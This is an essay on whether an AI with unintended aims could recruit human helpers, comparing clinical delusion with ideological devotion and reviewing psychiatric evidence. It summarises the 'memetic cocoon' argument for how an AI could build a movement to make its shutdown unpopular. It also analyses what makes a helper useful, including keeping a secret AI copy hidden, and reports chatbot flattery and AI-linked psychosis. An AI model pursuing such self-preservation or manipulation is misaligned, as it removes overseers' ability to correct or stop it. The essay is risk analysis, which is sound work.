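# Clinical Delusion and Ideological Devotion in People an AI Might Recruit

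## Why an AI might want human helpers, and what makes a helper useful

Some writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, consider a system that pursues aims its developers never intended. Such a system would have no body, so it might need a helper to move goods, sign a lease or win a vote. A helper is a person who acts on behalf of an AI system, knowingly or not.

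In 2025, newspapers reported that some users of ChatGPT and other chatbots had developed grandiose or paranoid beliefs during long conversations. The press called this "AI psychosis", a label that 404 Media describes as colloquial and not clinically accurate. The cases raised the question of whether an AI could recruit human helpers this way, or whether people in such a state would be useless to it. In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the cases as a small amount of evidence about how easily AI systems might manipulate healthy people. They grant that the chatbots of the time showed no strategy. For example, a chatbot with influence over a hedge fund manager did not press him to pay other vulnerable people to talk to it. In *Manipulating Minds*, researchers at the American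 think tank RAND expect the most plausible cases to be limited in scale and not concentrated among people who could affect national security.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the helper has a clinical delusion or is ideologically devoted, though in ordinary speech people in either condition are called "deluded". A clinical delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, that the person's culture does not explain, and that is a symptom of a mental disorder. Ideological devotion is firm commitment to a doctrine, leader or group by a person whose everyday abilities are intact.

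### Why a digital system might depend on people

An AI with an internet connection can already influence people in many ways. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI in contact with users could get their help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. They mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Their main example is GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT with a strong tendency to flatter. When OpenAI withdrew it, many users demanded it back, although nothing in its behaviour had aimed at winning supporters.

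That example supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a capable system with a plan could do far more. Asking a company to restore a product requires little sacrifice from the user and no particular skill or secrecy. The episode shows that a chatbot can gain willing helpers, but not what else they would or could do.

An AI with internet access can in principle do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It needs people for other things, such as handling objects, entering buildings, holding jobs and licences, and lending political influence. Robots could take over some of this work. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's robots lack good software more than they lack good hardware, and that a sufficiently capable AI could supply the software. If they are right, the AI would depend on people only temporarily, though it is uncertain for how long.

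In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how a team of three started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on once no people were left to maintain it. The AI would therefore need human helpers until it could manage without them, and would have to reach that point without losing them or alarming everyone else. These requirements apply only to complete extinction, and a system with a smaller aim, such as avoiding replacement,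 might need far less.

Many older arguments about AI risk leave out human helpers because they assume a system so powerful that it hardly needs any. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses rely heavily on AIs that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, such a system faces much more complex trade-offs, and it might give up other things to get human support.

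### The memetic cocoon argument

The most developed argument for why an AI might want a movement of human supporters is *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2025 and later revised. "Memetic" refers to how ideas spread from person to person, and the cocoon is a layer of human support around the AI. The author imagines a system with a deep, perhaps superhuman, understanding of history and psychology, wide permission to talk to people, and no safe way to seize physical infrastructure.

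1. This middling level of capability may last a long time. Nobody can assume that developers will pass quickly to systems able to take power directly.
2. During that time the best systems may run only in a handful of large data centres, where people can switch them off.
3. As long as people can do so, they stand in the way of whatever aims the system has.
4. An open attempt to seize physical power is a mistake unless success is certain, because failure would lead the owners, or some government, to shut the system down.
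5. Changing what people believe is cheaper and less alarming. Human leaders have converted whole societies to new doctrines, and an AI can produce text and images at almost no cost.

The author concludes from these premises that such a system would build a movement first and pursue physical power later. The movement would be meant to make shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

The essay also explains why partial measures would not be enough. A partly built drone factory would attract attention long before it was useful in a conflict. Winning over a few of the company's staff might split the company and would not protect against legislators, the public or foreign states. A broad movement would protect against those threats too.

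The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Some leaders have won over whole nations, but we can't learn much from their successes about how often such attempts fail. The author adds in the revised version that perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public will switch to fanatical new beliefs with little resistance, and calls this group a foothold from which a movement could reach institutions and then the higher social classes. The author gives no source for the figure and offers it as an impression of history.

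The essay, however, concedes that fanatics alone "can be socially discredited", and it expects followers to range "from true believer to opportunist". Some would revere the AI literally, while others would treat the reverence as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between people and machines. Others would believe none of it and join because they expected the AI to win. The essay also expects the movement to grow by delivering material benefits, which takes competent administrators. Its argument therefore requires many followers who can run things, and would fail if everyone who joined were too ill to work.

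The author accepts two of the main objections to the scenario. First, it needs a long interval in which AI can sway populations but can neither improve itself rapidly nor take over infrastructure. The author replies that this interval must exist, since the ablest human leaders have swayed nations without being able to hack every power station, but admits that it could end quickly. Second, the scenario needs a single dominant system, or something close to one. If many developers can build capable systems and faster routes to power exist, one of those systems will probably try a faster route before a slow movement matures. In late 2025, the author rated the single-system condition two on a scale where ten most favours the threat.

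The same policy can also favour one of the two conditions and work against the other. A legal limit on the computing power used for training, an idea the author associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prolong the middling period. But many more organisations could then build a system at the permitted limit, which would make a single dominant system less likely.

Another objection is that mass persuasion might be as dangerous for the AI as open force. The author disagrees, since people notice overt threats more readily than shifts in opinion and each step can be small. This is plausible for the early steps but less so for the later ones, because opponents could see a movement large enough to deter a shutdown. One reader added that the AI need not have its own aims, because a company could direct a capable system to turn public opinion in the company's favour. The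 author agreed and called the original scenario a little too narrow.

### Five components of usefulness

Whether a person could help an AI depends on more than belief. A helper is useful to the extent that they advance the AI's aim, and this usefulness has five components.

- **Willingness** is readiness to do what the AI asks, whether out of conviction, for pay, from fear, or in ignorance of who is asking.
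- **Ability** covers the skills a task needs and the everyday competence underneath them, such as planning a day or holding a sensible conversation.
- **Steadiness** is keeping to the task over time, without quitting, breaking down or wandering off to some other purpose.
- **Discretion** means neither revealing the work nor attracting attention to it.
- **Access** is what a person's position opens up: buildings, accounts, equipment, money or an audience.

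How much each component matters depends on the task, as two invented cases show. In the first, a helper collects a parcel from a locker and leaves it at an address across town. In the second, an engineer at a data centre keeps an unauthorised copy of an AI system running for a year, hides the cost in the accounts, and answers colleagues' questions about it.

| Component | The errand | The year of secret work |
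|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Enough for one afternoon | Enough to outlast doubt, boredom and fear of arrest |
| Ability | Following directions | Professional skill and a convincing manner |
| Steadiness | Almost none | Needed on every working day |
| Discretion | Little, since the helper knows little | Constant, at work and at home |
| Access | Being in the right town | A trusted post, which the helper must keep |

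The length of the task makes the largest difference. Suppose a helper has a 95 percent chance of getting through any given week without quitting, falling ill or revealing the work, and that each week is independent of the last. That is plenty for the errand, but the helper's chance of lasting 52 weeks is only about 7 percent (0.95^52). With a 99 percent chance each week, it would be about 59 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show how a weekly risk that hardly affects a short task can ruin a long one. Failure also does more damage in the long task. Someone else can collect the parcel tomorrow, but an engineer who breaks down in front of colleagues may expose the whole arrangement.

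The components also depend on one another. Functional impairment, meaning a reduced capacity to work, plan, maintain relationships or look after oneself, lowers ability first. If the engineer then loses the job, they also lose access, however strong their conviction. Greater willingness cannot make up for these losses and may make the helper even less useful, because an ardent helper who talks to everyone about the mission has little discretion.

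The mass following in the memetic cocoon argument needs a different mix of qualities. A supporter who votes, signs petitions or attends demonstrations needs only modest ability, and secrecy would defeat the purpose, because support must be visible to deter anyone. But the movement's organisers need about as much ability and steadiness as the engineer.

Access is the component that most concerns the RAND researchers. The worst cases they consider involve targeting particular people or groups whose impaired judgement, or whose deliberate harmful acts, could affect national security functions. Only those who act deliberately are clearly helpers. An official who becomes psychotic and makes dangerous decisions may do great damage without advancing any of the AI's aims, so we can't judge how useful a person would be to an AI only from the harm they could cause.

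### Two meanings of "deluded"

The claim that an AI's followers would be useless often rests on a short argument:

1. Deluded people are impaired.
2. Followers of an AI would be deluded.
3. So followers of an AI would be impaired.

"Deluded" changes meaning between the argument's first line and its second, so the argument only looks valid. In the first line it refers to clinical delusion, often as part of psychosis, which McGill University describes as a loss of contact with reality. In the second it usually means only that the followers would hold a false and extravagant belief, such as that a chatbot is a god.

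The argument no longer looks like a proof once the word keeps the same meaning throughout. If the meaning is clinical, the second line makes the large claim that only people with a mental disorder would follow an AI, which nobody can establish by pointing out how strange the belief is. If the meaning is the everyday one, the first line is false, because many people hold false beliefs and still go to work and bring up children. The argument also doesn't cover opportunists or paid or unwitting helpers, who need not hold any false belief about the AI's nature.

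Psychiatric practice already distinguishes clinical delusion from shared belief. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that his profession doesn't count any widely held idea as a delusion. A person whose whole congregation believes in demon attacks may share the belief and otherwise be "a totally functional individual". He likewise calls QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, "non-psychotic by definition". He thinks the exemption is partly political self-protection, since no psychiatrist wants to commit someone for belonging to a minority religion, but that it also reflects how healthy people pick up odd ideas from those around them. Because the rule only classifies beliefs, evidence is still needed to judge whether a given believer is well, or whether members of a given movement can plan and keep secrets.

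Writers easily conflate the two meanings. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an article in a Canadian student newspaper, introduces Robotheism as a growing new religious movement whose followers believe they have awakened a god inside their chatbots. A few lines later, it describes them as "actually suffering from AI psychosis". The article thus suggests both that these people might organise and that they need treatment.

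The same confusion can make the danger look larger as well as smaller. The memetic cocoon essay rated the influence of current AI at three out of ten, citing as evidence of influence an ability to induce psychosis in vulnerable individuals. Even if AI has that ability, the scenario requires a different one, the ability to win over people who can recruit others and administer a movement.

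## Clinical delusion and what it does to the capacity to act

Psychiatrists diagnose delusions mainly with two manuals, whose current editions are the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Neither manual includes incompetence in its definition of a delusion, so how much a delusion reduces someone's capacity to act depends largely on the illness it belongs to.

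### How the manuals define a delusion

DSM-5-TR defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western meditators, notes that this wording is broad enough to include religious beliefs and conspiracy theories. The longer definition in the DSM-5 glossary, reproduced in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, is limited to false beliefs, based on a mistaken inference about external reality, that a person holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and that others in the same culture or subculture do not ordinarily accept. The ICD-11 wording is similar. According to CISMeF's *Delusion*, a page in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, the belief is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", and contrary evidence changes it only briefly or not at all.

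*On the fixed nature of delusions* separates several parts of fixity, the first element. They are conviction (roughly, how sure the person is), incorrigibility (whether evidence can correct the belief), persistence (how long it lasts) and stability (how little it varies). A patient can also revise the details of a delusion and keep its core. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard, 2026) describes a proposal by Rossi Monti, who compared some delusions to scientific theories. He proposed that patients adjust an outer belt of beliefs to meet objections, while an emotionally charged core stays the same throughout the illness. A deluded person can therefore learn new facts and respond to them, often by using them to protect the delusion.

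A delusional belief can happen to be true, so falsity is not a reliable test of delusion. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* gives the example of someone who is certain that the authorities are secretly watching and finds evidence of it in every trivial event. If the authorities happened to be watching, the belief would be true, but the person would still have reached it in a disordered way. This matters in scenarios where an AI recruits people, because a helper who believed that an AI had chosen them for a secret task might be right.

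The third element is the exception for beliefs that are normal in a person's culture, which Scott Alexander applied to QAnon. ICD-11 extends it even to the most extreme ideas. *Delusions*, a Johns Hopkins guide by Chen-MacLean and Ruble, uses the word "idiosyncratic" for the requirement that a delusion fall outside the person's cultural norms. World Of Taxonomy's *Religious delusion* defines religious delusions as delusions with religious themes whose content other members of the person's own religious group do not accept as possible. CISMeF's *Bizarre delusion* (2026) requires a bizarre delusion to involve something physically impossible within the person's cultural context. A clinician therefore has to know the patient's community as well as the belief. Psychiatrists disagree about some borderline cases, such as overvalued ideas and delusions that two or more people share.

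*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* quotes a definition by McKay, Langdon and Coltheart that also requires a delusion to jeopardise the person's day-to-day functioning. If everyone used that definition, the claim that deluded people are impaired would be automatically true but less informative, since a believer who coped well would no longer count as deluded.

### Three conditions that people call "psychotic"

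About 2 to 3 percent of people in the UK and Australia experience psychosis at some point, according to Orygen's *Psychosis patients 'living in metaphor'* (2026), and the first episode commonly comes between ages 16 and 30. The word "psychotic" covers several illnesses, and three matter most here.

In schizophrenia, delusions occur alongside other symptoms, including hallucinations, disorganised thinking, a feeling that some outside force controls one's thoughts or body, and "negative symptoms" such as loss of motivation. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood with raised energy and little need for sleep, usually as part of bipolar disorder. People in severe mania may develop grandiose delusions, such as believing they have unique powers or a mission to save the world. Delusional disorder consists of one delusion or a set of related ones, with few other symptoms. It must last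 at least a month under DSM-5-TR, according to *Delusional Disorder* (Bourgeois, 2022), and typically lasts at least three months under ICD-11. The disorder is rare. Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?* cites a DSM-5-TR estimate of around 0.2 percent of the population.

### Employment and cognitive tests

Employment is a rough measure of usefulness, since a job requires ability and steadiness and usually brings some access. *Employment trends in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in Spain* (Llorca-Bofí, Anmella and colleagues, 2026) used records from the country's public primary care system to compare about 140,000 working-age adults with schizophrenia, 149,000 with bipolar disorder and 26 million with other diagnoses.

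| Status at the end of 2023, ages 20 to 64 | Schizophrenia | Bipolar disorder | Other diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.2% | 38.3% | 62.5% |
| Unemployed | 7.1% | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| On a disability pension | 49.3% | 26.5% | 6.3% |
| Economically inactive | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Other statuses | 16.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |

Psychotic episodes do not fully explain these large gaps. The Spanish data are separate yearly snapshots, so they can't show whether people lost jobs by falling ill. The researchers also name stigma and discrimination among the barriers to work. In Sweden, only 24 percent of people with schizophrenia and 45 percent of those with bipolar disorder had a job three years before their first diagnosis (Holm, Taipale and colleagues, 2020, *Employment among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder*).

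Employment rates also vary with the kind of work available. *Vocational Profile and Correlates of Employment in People With Schizophrenia* cites rates from 10.2 percent in Norway to 30.3 percent in Germany, and a Chinese study that found 93.9 percent in rural areas and 26.7 percent in towns. Many people with schizophrenia can evidently do some work. The low urban figure is more relevant to the engineer in the earlier example, who needs a skilled job in a data centre.

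Cognitive tests measure ability more directly. *Cognitive Function and Variability in Antipsychotic Drug–Naive Patients With First-Episode Psychosis* (Lee, Cernvall and colleagues, 2024) combined 50 studies with 2,625 patients and 2,917 healthy controls. The patients were in their first episode of psychosis and had never taken antipsychotic drugs, so side effects of those drugs cannot explain the results. They scored lower than the controls in all seven areas tested. The gap ranged from 0.88 standard deviations in executive function (here mainly mental flexibility) to 1.16 in processing speed. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient scored below roughly 81 to 88 percent of the controls, depending on the area.

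Those averages hide wide differences between patients. With a gap of one standard deviation and equal spread in both groups, about one patient in six would still score above the average control. Lee and colleagues found that patients' scores varied about 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as controls', relative to each group's average. Dividing by the patients' lower average inflates this ratio somewhat, but a diagnosis of psychosis is still a poor guide to what a particular person can do.

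In bipolar disorder, the size of the deficit depends on the phase of the illness. *Neurocognitive function across different phases of bipolar disorder* reports scores on a short set of tests covering verbal fluency and mental speed. Patients in a manic or hypomanic phase (hypomania is a milder form of mania) scored 1.82 standard deviations below healthy controls. Patients in depression scored 2.96 below, and those between episodes scored 1.03 below. *Domain-specific cognitive function in euthymic bipolar disorder* (Swidzinski, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025) describes the deficit between episodes as a predictor of poor functioning at work and in social life.

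### How schizophrenia disrupts a plan

Disorganised thinking does the most obvious damage to a person's ability to act. Carrying out a plan requires keeping its steps in order, remembering which ones are done and noticing when circumstances change. A person with disorganised thinking may skip or repeat steps, or give an explanation that nobody can follow. This might not matter for someone collecting a parcel, but it would for the engineer, who has to keep a false set of accounts consistent for a year.

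Loss of motivation reduces willingness and steadiness. A person may sincerely believe in a mission and still not get out of bed to carry it out, so strong belief is a poor predictor of action here. Psychiatrists also describe "double bookkeeping", in which a patient lives in both the delusional world and the ordinary one and does not consistently act on the delusion. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues list double bookkeeping among the characteristic features of schizophrenia.

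Delusion can also make a person less discreet. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* quotes a person who came to believe that colleagues could read their thoughts and converse with them silently. Someone who believes this may see no point in keeping a secret, or may act as though others already know it. The employment figures suggest that few people with schizophrenia hold jobs that give them sensitive access, although someone who falls ill while in such a job may keep a pass and passwords for a while.

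These effects need not be permanent. *Schizophrenia outcomes in the 21st century* (Huxley, Krayer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 47 observational studies and put complete recovery at about 38 percent overall and 57 percent after a first episode. A Danish registry paper, *The influence of clinical and sociodemographic variables on employment and education*, cites a lower figure of about 14 percent for schizophrenia when recovery includes everyday functioning. Recovery would restore much of a person's ability to act, but someone who helped an AI only because of a delusion would probably lose their reason to help.

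### How mania can raise output before judgement fails

A person in early mania may well be more useful than usual for a short time. With more energy and less need for sleep, they can work longer hours, and confidence makes it easier to approach strangers or start a project. In DSM-5-TR, a hypomanic episode involves increased energy and an observable change in functioning without marked impairment, but an episode with delusions counts as manic. Someone with a grandiose delusion has therefore usually passed the stage when extra energy is most likely to help.

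People can also be more active during a manic episode without working well. In *Cognitive function and social cognition in adolescents with bipolar disorder*, 55 patients in a manic episode did moderately worse than 40 in remission on processing speed, attention and the ability to hold back a response (inhibition). The manic patients were also taking higher doses of antipsychotic drugs, which may account for part of the gap. Poor inhibition is a particular problem in a helper, because keeping a task secret largely means holding back words and actions.

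Sleeplessness makes these problems worse. A tired person makes more errors and notices fewer of them, and lost sleep can intensify mania, so the extra working hours tend to lead to a collapse later. A person can also spend a sleepless night on something that takes great endurance but is of no use to anyone else. In one account in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, the writer believed that they had to stand up to the devil, and stood still in a room until sunrise, concentrating on sending love and peace to the outside world.

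A manic person may thus be very willing to help for a few days and then move to a new project. Discretion is poor because fast, constant talk and reckless spending attract attention. Access may start out better than in schizophrenia, because more people with bipolar disorder have jobs, but someone can lose a post that took years to reach after a single episode. A manic helper could suit a short task that needs boldness and no secrecy, but the year of hidden work would be almost impossible.

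### Delusional disorder and the people who still function

Delusional disorder is the main example of a delusional illness that leaves people largely able to act. DSM-5 states that in this disorder "functioning is not markedly impaired, and behavior is not obviously bizarre or odd". Find-A-Code's *6A24 Delusional disorder* gives the ICD-11 description, in which the person's emotions, speech and behaviour are typically unaffected apart from actions and attitudes related to the delusion. Merck Manuals' *Delusional Disorder* adds that people usually stay functional and employed, and that the illness tends to begin in middle age or later. By then many have a career that gives them access a young patient with schizophrenia rarely has.

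The thinking in this disorder can be very orderly. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues reexamined case descriptions by six psychiatrists who shaped the concept, among them Emil Kraepelin and Karl Jaspers. These patients worked hard to make their delusions consistent with each other and with the shared social world. They removed contradictions, left no room for chance, and usually kept their delusions physically possible. These skills would also help someone make and follow a plan.

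The evidence suggests that people with delusional disorder are more impaired than the diagnostic criteria imply. De Diego Ruiz, González González and Martínez Díaz-Caneja (2021) point out in *A systematic review of cognition and functionality in delusional disorder* that the assumption of no impairment lacks empirical validation. In *Deficits in Executive and Memory Processes in Delusional Disorder*, 86 patients did worse than 343 healthy controls on most tests of memory and mental control, even after adjustment for age, sex, education and earlier IQ.

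Differences in age complicate the comparison between delusional disorder and schizophrenia. *Age-matched versus non-age-matched comparison of clinical and functional differences* (Hui, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight studies. Comparisons of everyday functioning that did not match patients for age all favoured people with delusional disorder, while age-matched comparisons gave mixed results, though these patients still had fewer hospital stays. Much of their advantage may come from falling ill later, after they have built a career and a circle of friends. *Functional and clinical outcomes of delusional disorder and schizophrenia patients*, a four-year follow-up of first-episode patients, also found no clear difference, with 63.4 percent of those with delusional disorder and 66.7 percent of those with schizophrenia working or studying.

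Selection affects these figures in both directions. The criteria exclude people with marked impairment beyond the effects of the delusion, so the remaining patients look capable almost by definition. But the most capable people with the disorder may never see a psychiatrist, because they manage well and do not think they are ill. Clinical samples would miss them and so exaggerate the average impairment. It is safe to conclude that some people with a clinical delusion can hold a job and carry out a complicated plan, but nobody has a good count of how many.

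Their usefulness is limited mainly by suspicion and the narrowness of their concern. A person who sees hidden motives everywhere is difficult to work with because he keeps checking, accuses partners and refuses ordinary requests. On the parcel errand, a stranger standing near the locker could be enough to make him stop. These patients are strongly willing only when a task touches the delusion, and a man convinced of his wife's infidelity has no particular reason to hide an AI's computing costs. They can be very steady, since the delusion may last for years, but this steadiness serves their own cause. Their discretion is doubtful because many keep looking for confirmation of their beliefs and try to make other people accept them.

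### Whether anyone can steer a deluded person

A delusion makes it harder for an AI to rely on a helper to do what it asks. Jaspers described a patient whose doctor asked him to write his *curriculum vitae*. The patient was convinced that the doctor had said *periculum vitae*, a threat to his life, and could not be talked out of it. Another of Jaspers' patients remembered someone calling his wife a "floral arrangement", *Blumenarrangement* in German. Once he became jealous, he "knew" that the phrase had referred to her affair with a Mr Blum. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues use such cases to illustrate how patients fit ordinary remarks into a delusion they already hold.

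The same can happen to an instruction. The person may carry it out, but for their own reasons and in a way the sender did not intend, or they may decide that the sender is part of the plot. The writer who kept watch against the devil also believed in a figure called Ramona, the representative of Mars. In the delusion, Ramona became angry after the devil's defeat because the devil had supplied Mars with energy, and the writer then believed that she wanted to kill them. This fear developed within a single night, and someone giving the writer orders could come under suspicion just as quickly.

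These case descriptions and personal recollections don't show how often deluded people follow instructions. Some requests would fit a person's delusion and meet no resistance, and a sender who could watch the person closely might notice when a request had gone wrong. But such influence would require constant attention and still not give the sender control over what the person did next. The difficulty is greatest in long tasks, where one misread message can undo months of work.

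Secrecy is another problem, because some people announce their plans. In 2021, after what McGill OSS calls a break from reality, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen.

### How often people with psychosis are violent

Violence is the action people most often associate with psychosis. People with schizophrenia spectrum disorders are more likely than the general population to be violent, but most never are. *Association of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders and Violence Perpetration in Adults and Adolescents* (Whiting, Gulati and colleagues, 2021) pooled 24 studies from 15 countries with 51,309 patients. Patients' odds of violence towards others were 4.5 times those of the general population for men and 10.2 times for women. In the studies based on official registers, fewer than one in 20 women and fewer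 than one in four men committed any violence over a period of up to 35 years.

The two kinds of figure are compatible because an odds ratio compares two groups and doesn't measure the absolute risk in either. If 5 percent of men in the general population commit a violent act over some period, odds 4.5 times as high mean that about 19 percent of men with schizophrenia would, and about four in five would not. For homicide the pooled ratio was 17.7, but killing is so rare that the absolute risk is still very small. If one person in 100,000 kills someone in a given year, that ratio implies about 18 in 100,000.

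It is also unclear how much of the increase psychosis itself causes. The psychiatrist Ronald Pies told The Hospitalist that it would be wrong to conclude from the 2021 analysis that these disorders in themselves make people violent. An earlier meta-analysis, *Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009), found that substance abuse appeared to account for part of the increase. *Situational Factors Impacting Harmful Behavior Towards Others Related to Mental Health* summarises a review of 110 studies in which the strongest risk factor among people with psychosis was a criminal history, which also predicts violence in people without psychosis.

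These statistics also count assaults, robberies, sexual offences, threats and arson whatever the reason behind them, and many such acts need no planning. A raised rate of violence therefore does not show that people with psychosis could carry out an attack that someone else designed. People with psychosis are also more likely to be victims of violence. In Sweden, *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence* compared people with psychiatric disorders of all kinds with their unaffected siblings and found them three to four times as likely to suffer violence. Their risk of committing violence was raised by about the same amount.

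## Firm conviction without psychosis, and where the line is disputed

Some people hold a belief as firmly as any deluded patient, and give up as much for it, but show no other sign of psychosis. Psychiatrists in the European tradition call a belief an "overvalued idea" when it dominates someone's life but isn't a delusion. In 2016, American forensic psychiatrists, who assess defendants for the courts, proposed the term "extreme overvalued belief" for a belief that a person shares with a group, defends with growing passion and may act on violently. Critics doubt that the term separates believers from patients as clearly as those psychiatrists hoped.

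### From the overvalued idea to the extreme overvalued belief

The German neuropsychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced the overvalued idea in 1892, in an article on crime and insanity. He returned to it in a later textbook, which *Extreme Overvalued Belief and the Legacy of Carl Wernicke* (Rahman, Meloy and Bauer, 2019) describes in detail. He thought that a person's ideas normally keep one another in check, but that a strongly emotional experience, such as an unfair court judgment, can give one idea so much weight that opposing thoughts no longer correct it and it directs the person's behaviour.

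Wernicke contrasted overvalued ideas with delusions and obsessions. A delusion seems to appear in the mind suddenly, while an obsession feels unwelcome and often senseless. People with an overvalued idea think events justify it, and they defend it as part of who they are. Wernicke believed clinicians could usually tell these states apart, though he knew of cases in which one turned into another. He also thought a whole society could share overvalued ideas, such as those about honour or cleanliness.

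Karl Jaspers held that an overvalued idea makes sense in light of someone's personality and life story, much as a passionate political conviction does. The psychiatrist Frank Fish observed that patients act on such ideas repeatedly and with determination, and he compared the drive to an instinct like nest building. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (Rahman, Hartz and colleagues, 2020) recounts both views. Fish's observation bears on how useful a recruit would be to an AI, because patients with schizophrenia often don't act consistently on their delusions. If Fish was right, strong belief is a better guide to action in people with overvalued ideas than in people with schizophrenia.

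British and American psychiatrists use different labels for many of the same patients. British textbooks class morbid jealousy, endless litigation over a grievance and the conviction of being infested with parasites as disorders of overvalued ideas. American texts diagnose many of these patients with delusional disorder. Some of the evidence that people with delusional disorder can hold jobs may therefore come from people whom a British psychiatrist would not call deluded.

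DSM-5 adds to the confusion by describing an overvalued idea as a belief that the person can admit may be untrue and that others in their culture do not ordinarily accept. Wernicke had said that others could share such an idea. ICD-11 is closer to his view because it allows overvalued ideas to have conventional religious or political content.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American psychiatrist Paul McHugh applied Wernicke's concept to terrorism. He stressed that the believer "relishes, amplifies, and defends" the idea instead of fighting it. Rahman, Resnick and Harry (2016), in *Anders Breivik*, turned this description into the definition of an extreme overvalued belief:

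- Others in the person's cultural, religious or subcultural group share the belief.
- The person often relishes, amplifies and defends it.
- Over time it becomes more dominant, more refined and more resistant to challenge.
- The person has an intense emotional commitment to it and may commit violence in its service.

The 2016 version added that the belief usually goes with an abnormal personality, but later versions leave this out. In *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* (2018), Rahman describes how such a belief might lead to violence. A person starts with beliefs that are normal in their group, then meets more extreme material and little that contradicts it, and finally accepts harming themselves or others for the cause.

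### How the tests for the two kinds of belief compare

*Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) collects several contrasts between delusions and overvalued beliefs. These contrasts and the definition above give a clinician five questions to ask.

| Question | Typical delusion | Typical extreme overvalued belief |
|---|---|---|
| Do others share it? | No | Yes, in a group or subculture |
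| How did it form? | Often suddenly | Gradually, in line with the person's values and history |
| Can the person explain it? | The reasons tend to be implausible | The reasons are fairly coherent |
| How does the person treat it? | Often with little concern for what others think | With relish, and with strong feelings about who agrees |
| Is thinking otherwise ordered? | Often not, with hallucinations or disorganised speech | Yes |

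Most of these tests are less reliable for delusional disorder, because patients often reason in an orderly way, refine their delusions and try to convince others. Their explanations may be coherent if one accepts the initial premise, and a slow onset does not rule out the diagnosis. The deciding test is therefore often whether other people share the belief.

The strangeness of a belief helps very little in distinguishing psychosis from firm conviction. Rahman cites a study that asked 343 religious psychiatric outpatients whether demons might have caused their illness. Of those with schizophrenia, 56 percent thought so, but so did 48 percent of those with anxiety disorders and 23 percent of those with adjustment disorders, which are reactions to stressful events.

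The British psychiatrist Andrew Sims advised clinicians to consider the rest of a person's life as well as the belief. A religious belief suggests illness if the experience takes the form of a known symptom, if other symptoms accompany it, and if the person's life afterwards follows the course of a mental disorder instead of becoming richer. In their paper on Breivik, Rahman and colleagues extend this advice to political beliefs. They add that the impairment must have begun well before any crime and be unrelated to it; otherwise, an evaluator could treat the crime itself as proof of illness.

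### The two evaluations of Anders Breivik

On 22 July 2011, the Norwegian Anders Breivik killed 77 people, most of them young, with a bomb in Oslo and a shooting on the island of Utøya. Hours earlier he had emailed a 1,500-page text against multiculturalism and the Labour Party to several thousand people. He called himself a saviour of Christianity and expected to become regent of Norway after a coup. He also said he was a member of the Knights Templar, a medieval order that had disbanded centuries before, but investigators found no convincing evidence that any such order existed in 2011.

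The first pair of court-appointed psychiatrists diagnosed Anders Breivik with paranoid schizophrenia and considered him legally insane. After a public outcry, the Oslo district court appointed a second pair, who found that he was not psychotic. According to Rahman and colleagues, neither team found hallucinations, grossly disorganised behaviour or a serious cognitive impairment in daily life. Both thought that he was pathologically grandiose, but they disagreed about how to explain what they saw.

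The first team took his rambling text as a sign of disorganised thinking and thought he had invented words. The second team found he had copied long passages from other writers and carefully edited them to fit his extremist views. The first team read his withdrawal from other people before the attack as a negative symptom of schizophrenia, but the second thought he had been hiding his plans. The second team attributed his grandiosity to a severe narcissistic personality disorder combined with pathological lying.

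The court accepted the second team's conclusion and sentenced Breivik to 21 years in prison on 24 August 2012 (Melle, 2013, *The Breivik case and what psychiatrists can learn from it*). The judges thought the first team should have consulted experts on right-wing ideology before dismissing his grand claims as culturally implausible.

Norwegian law gave the diagnosis unusual weight. *Ryddighet transparens og fakta* (2012), an article in a Norwegian psychology journal, explains that a person who is psychotic at the time of a crime can escape criminal responsibility in Norway even if they planned the crime for reasons unrelated to the illness. It also reports that most expert witnesses rejected a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, but it treats an isolated paranoid psychosis as a possibility that still needed attention.

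The verdict didn't settle the medical question. *Delusions and Responsibility for Action* describes an interpretation, favoured by Melle, in which Breivik had schizophrenia all along but his symptoms had become less obvious by the second evaluation. By then he had distanced himself from many of his wildest claims and suggested that he had merely wanted to believe in his leading role among the Templars. This change fits a fading psychosis, but also a boastful man who thought an insanity verdict would discredit his cause.

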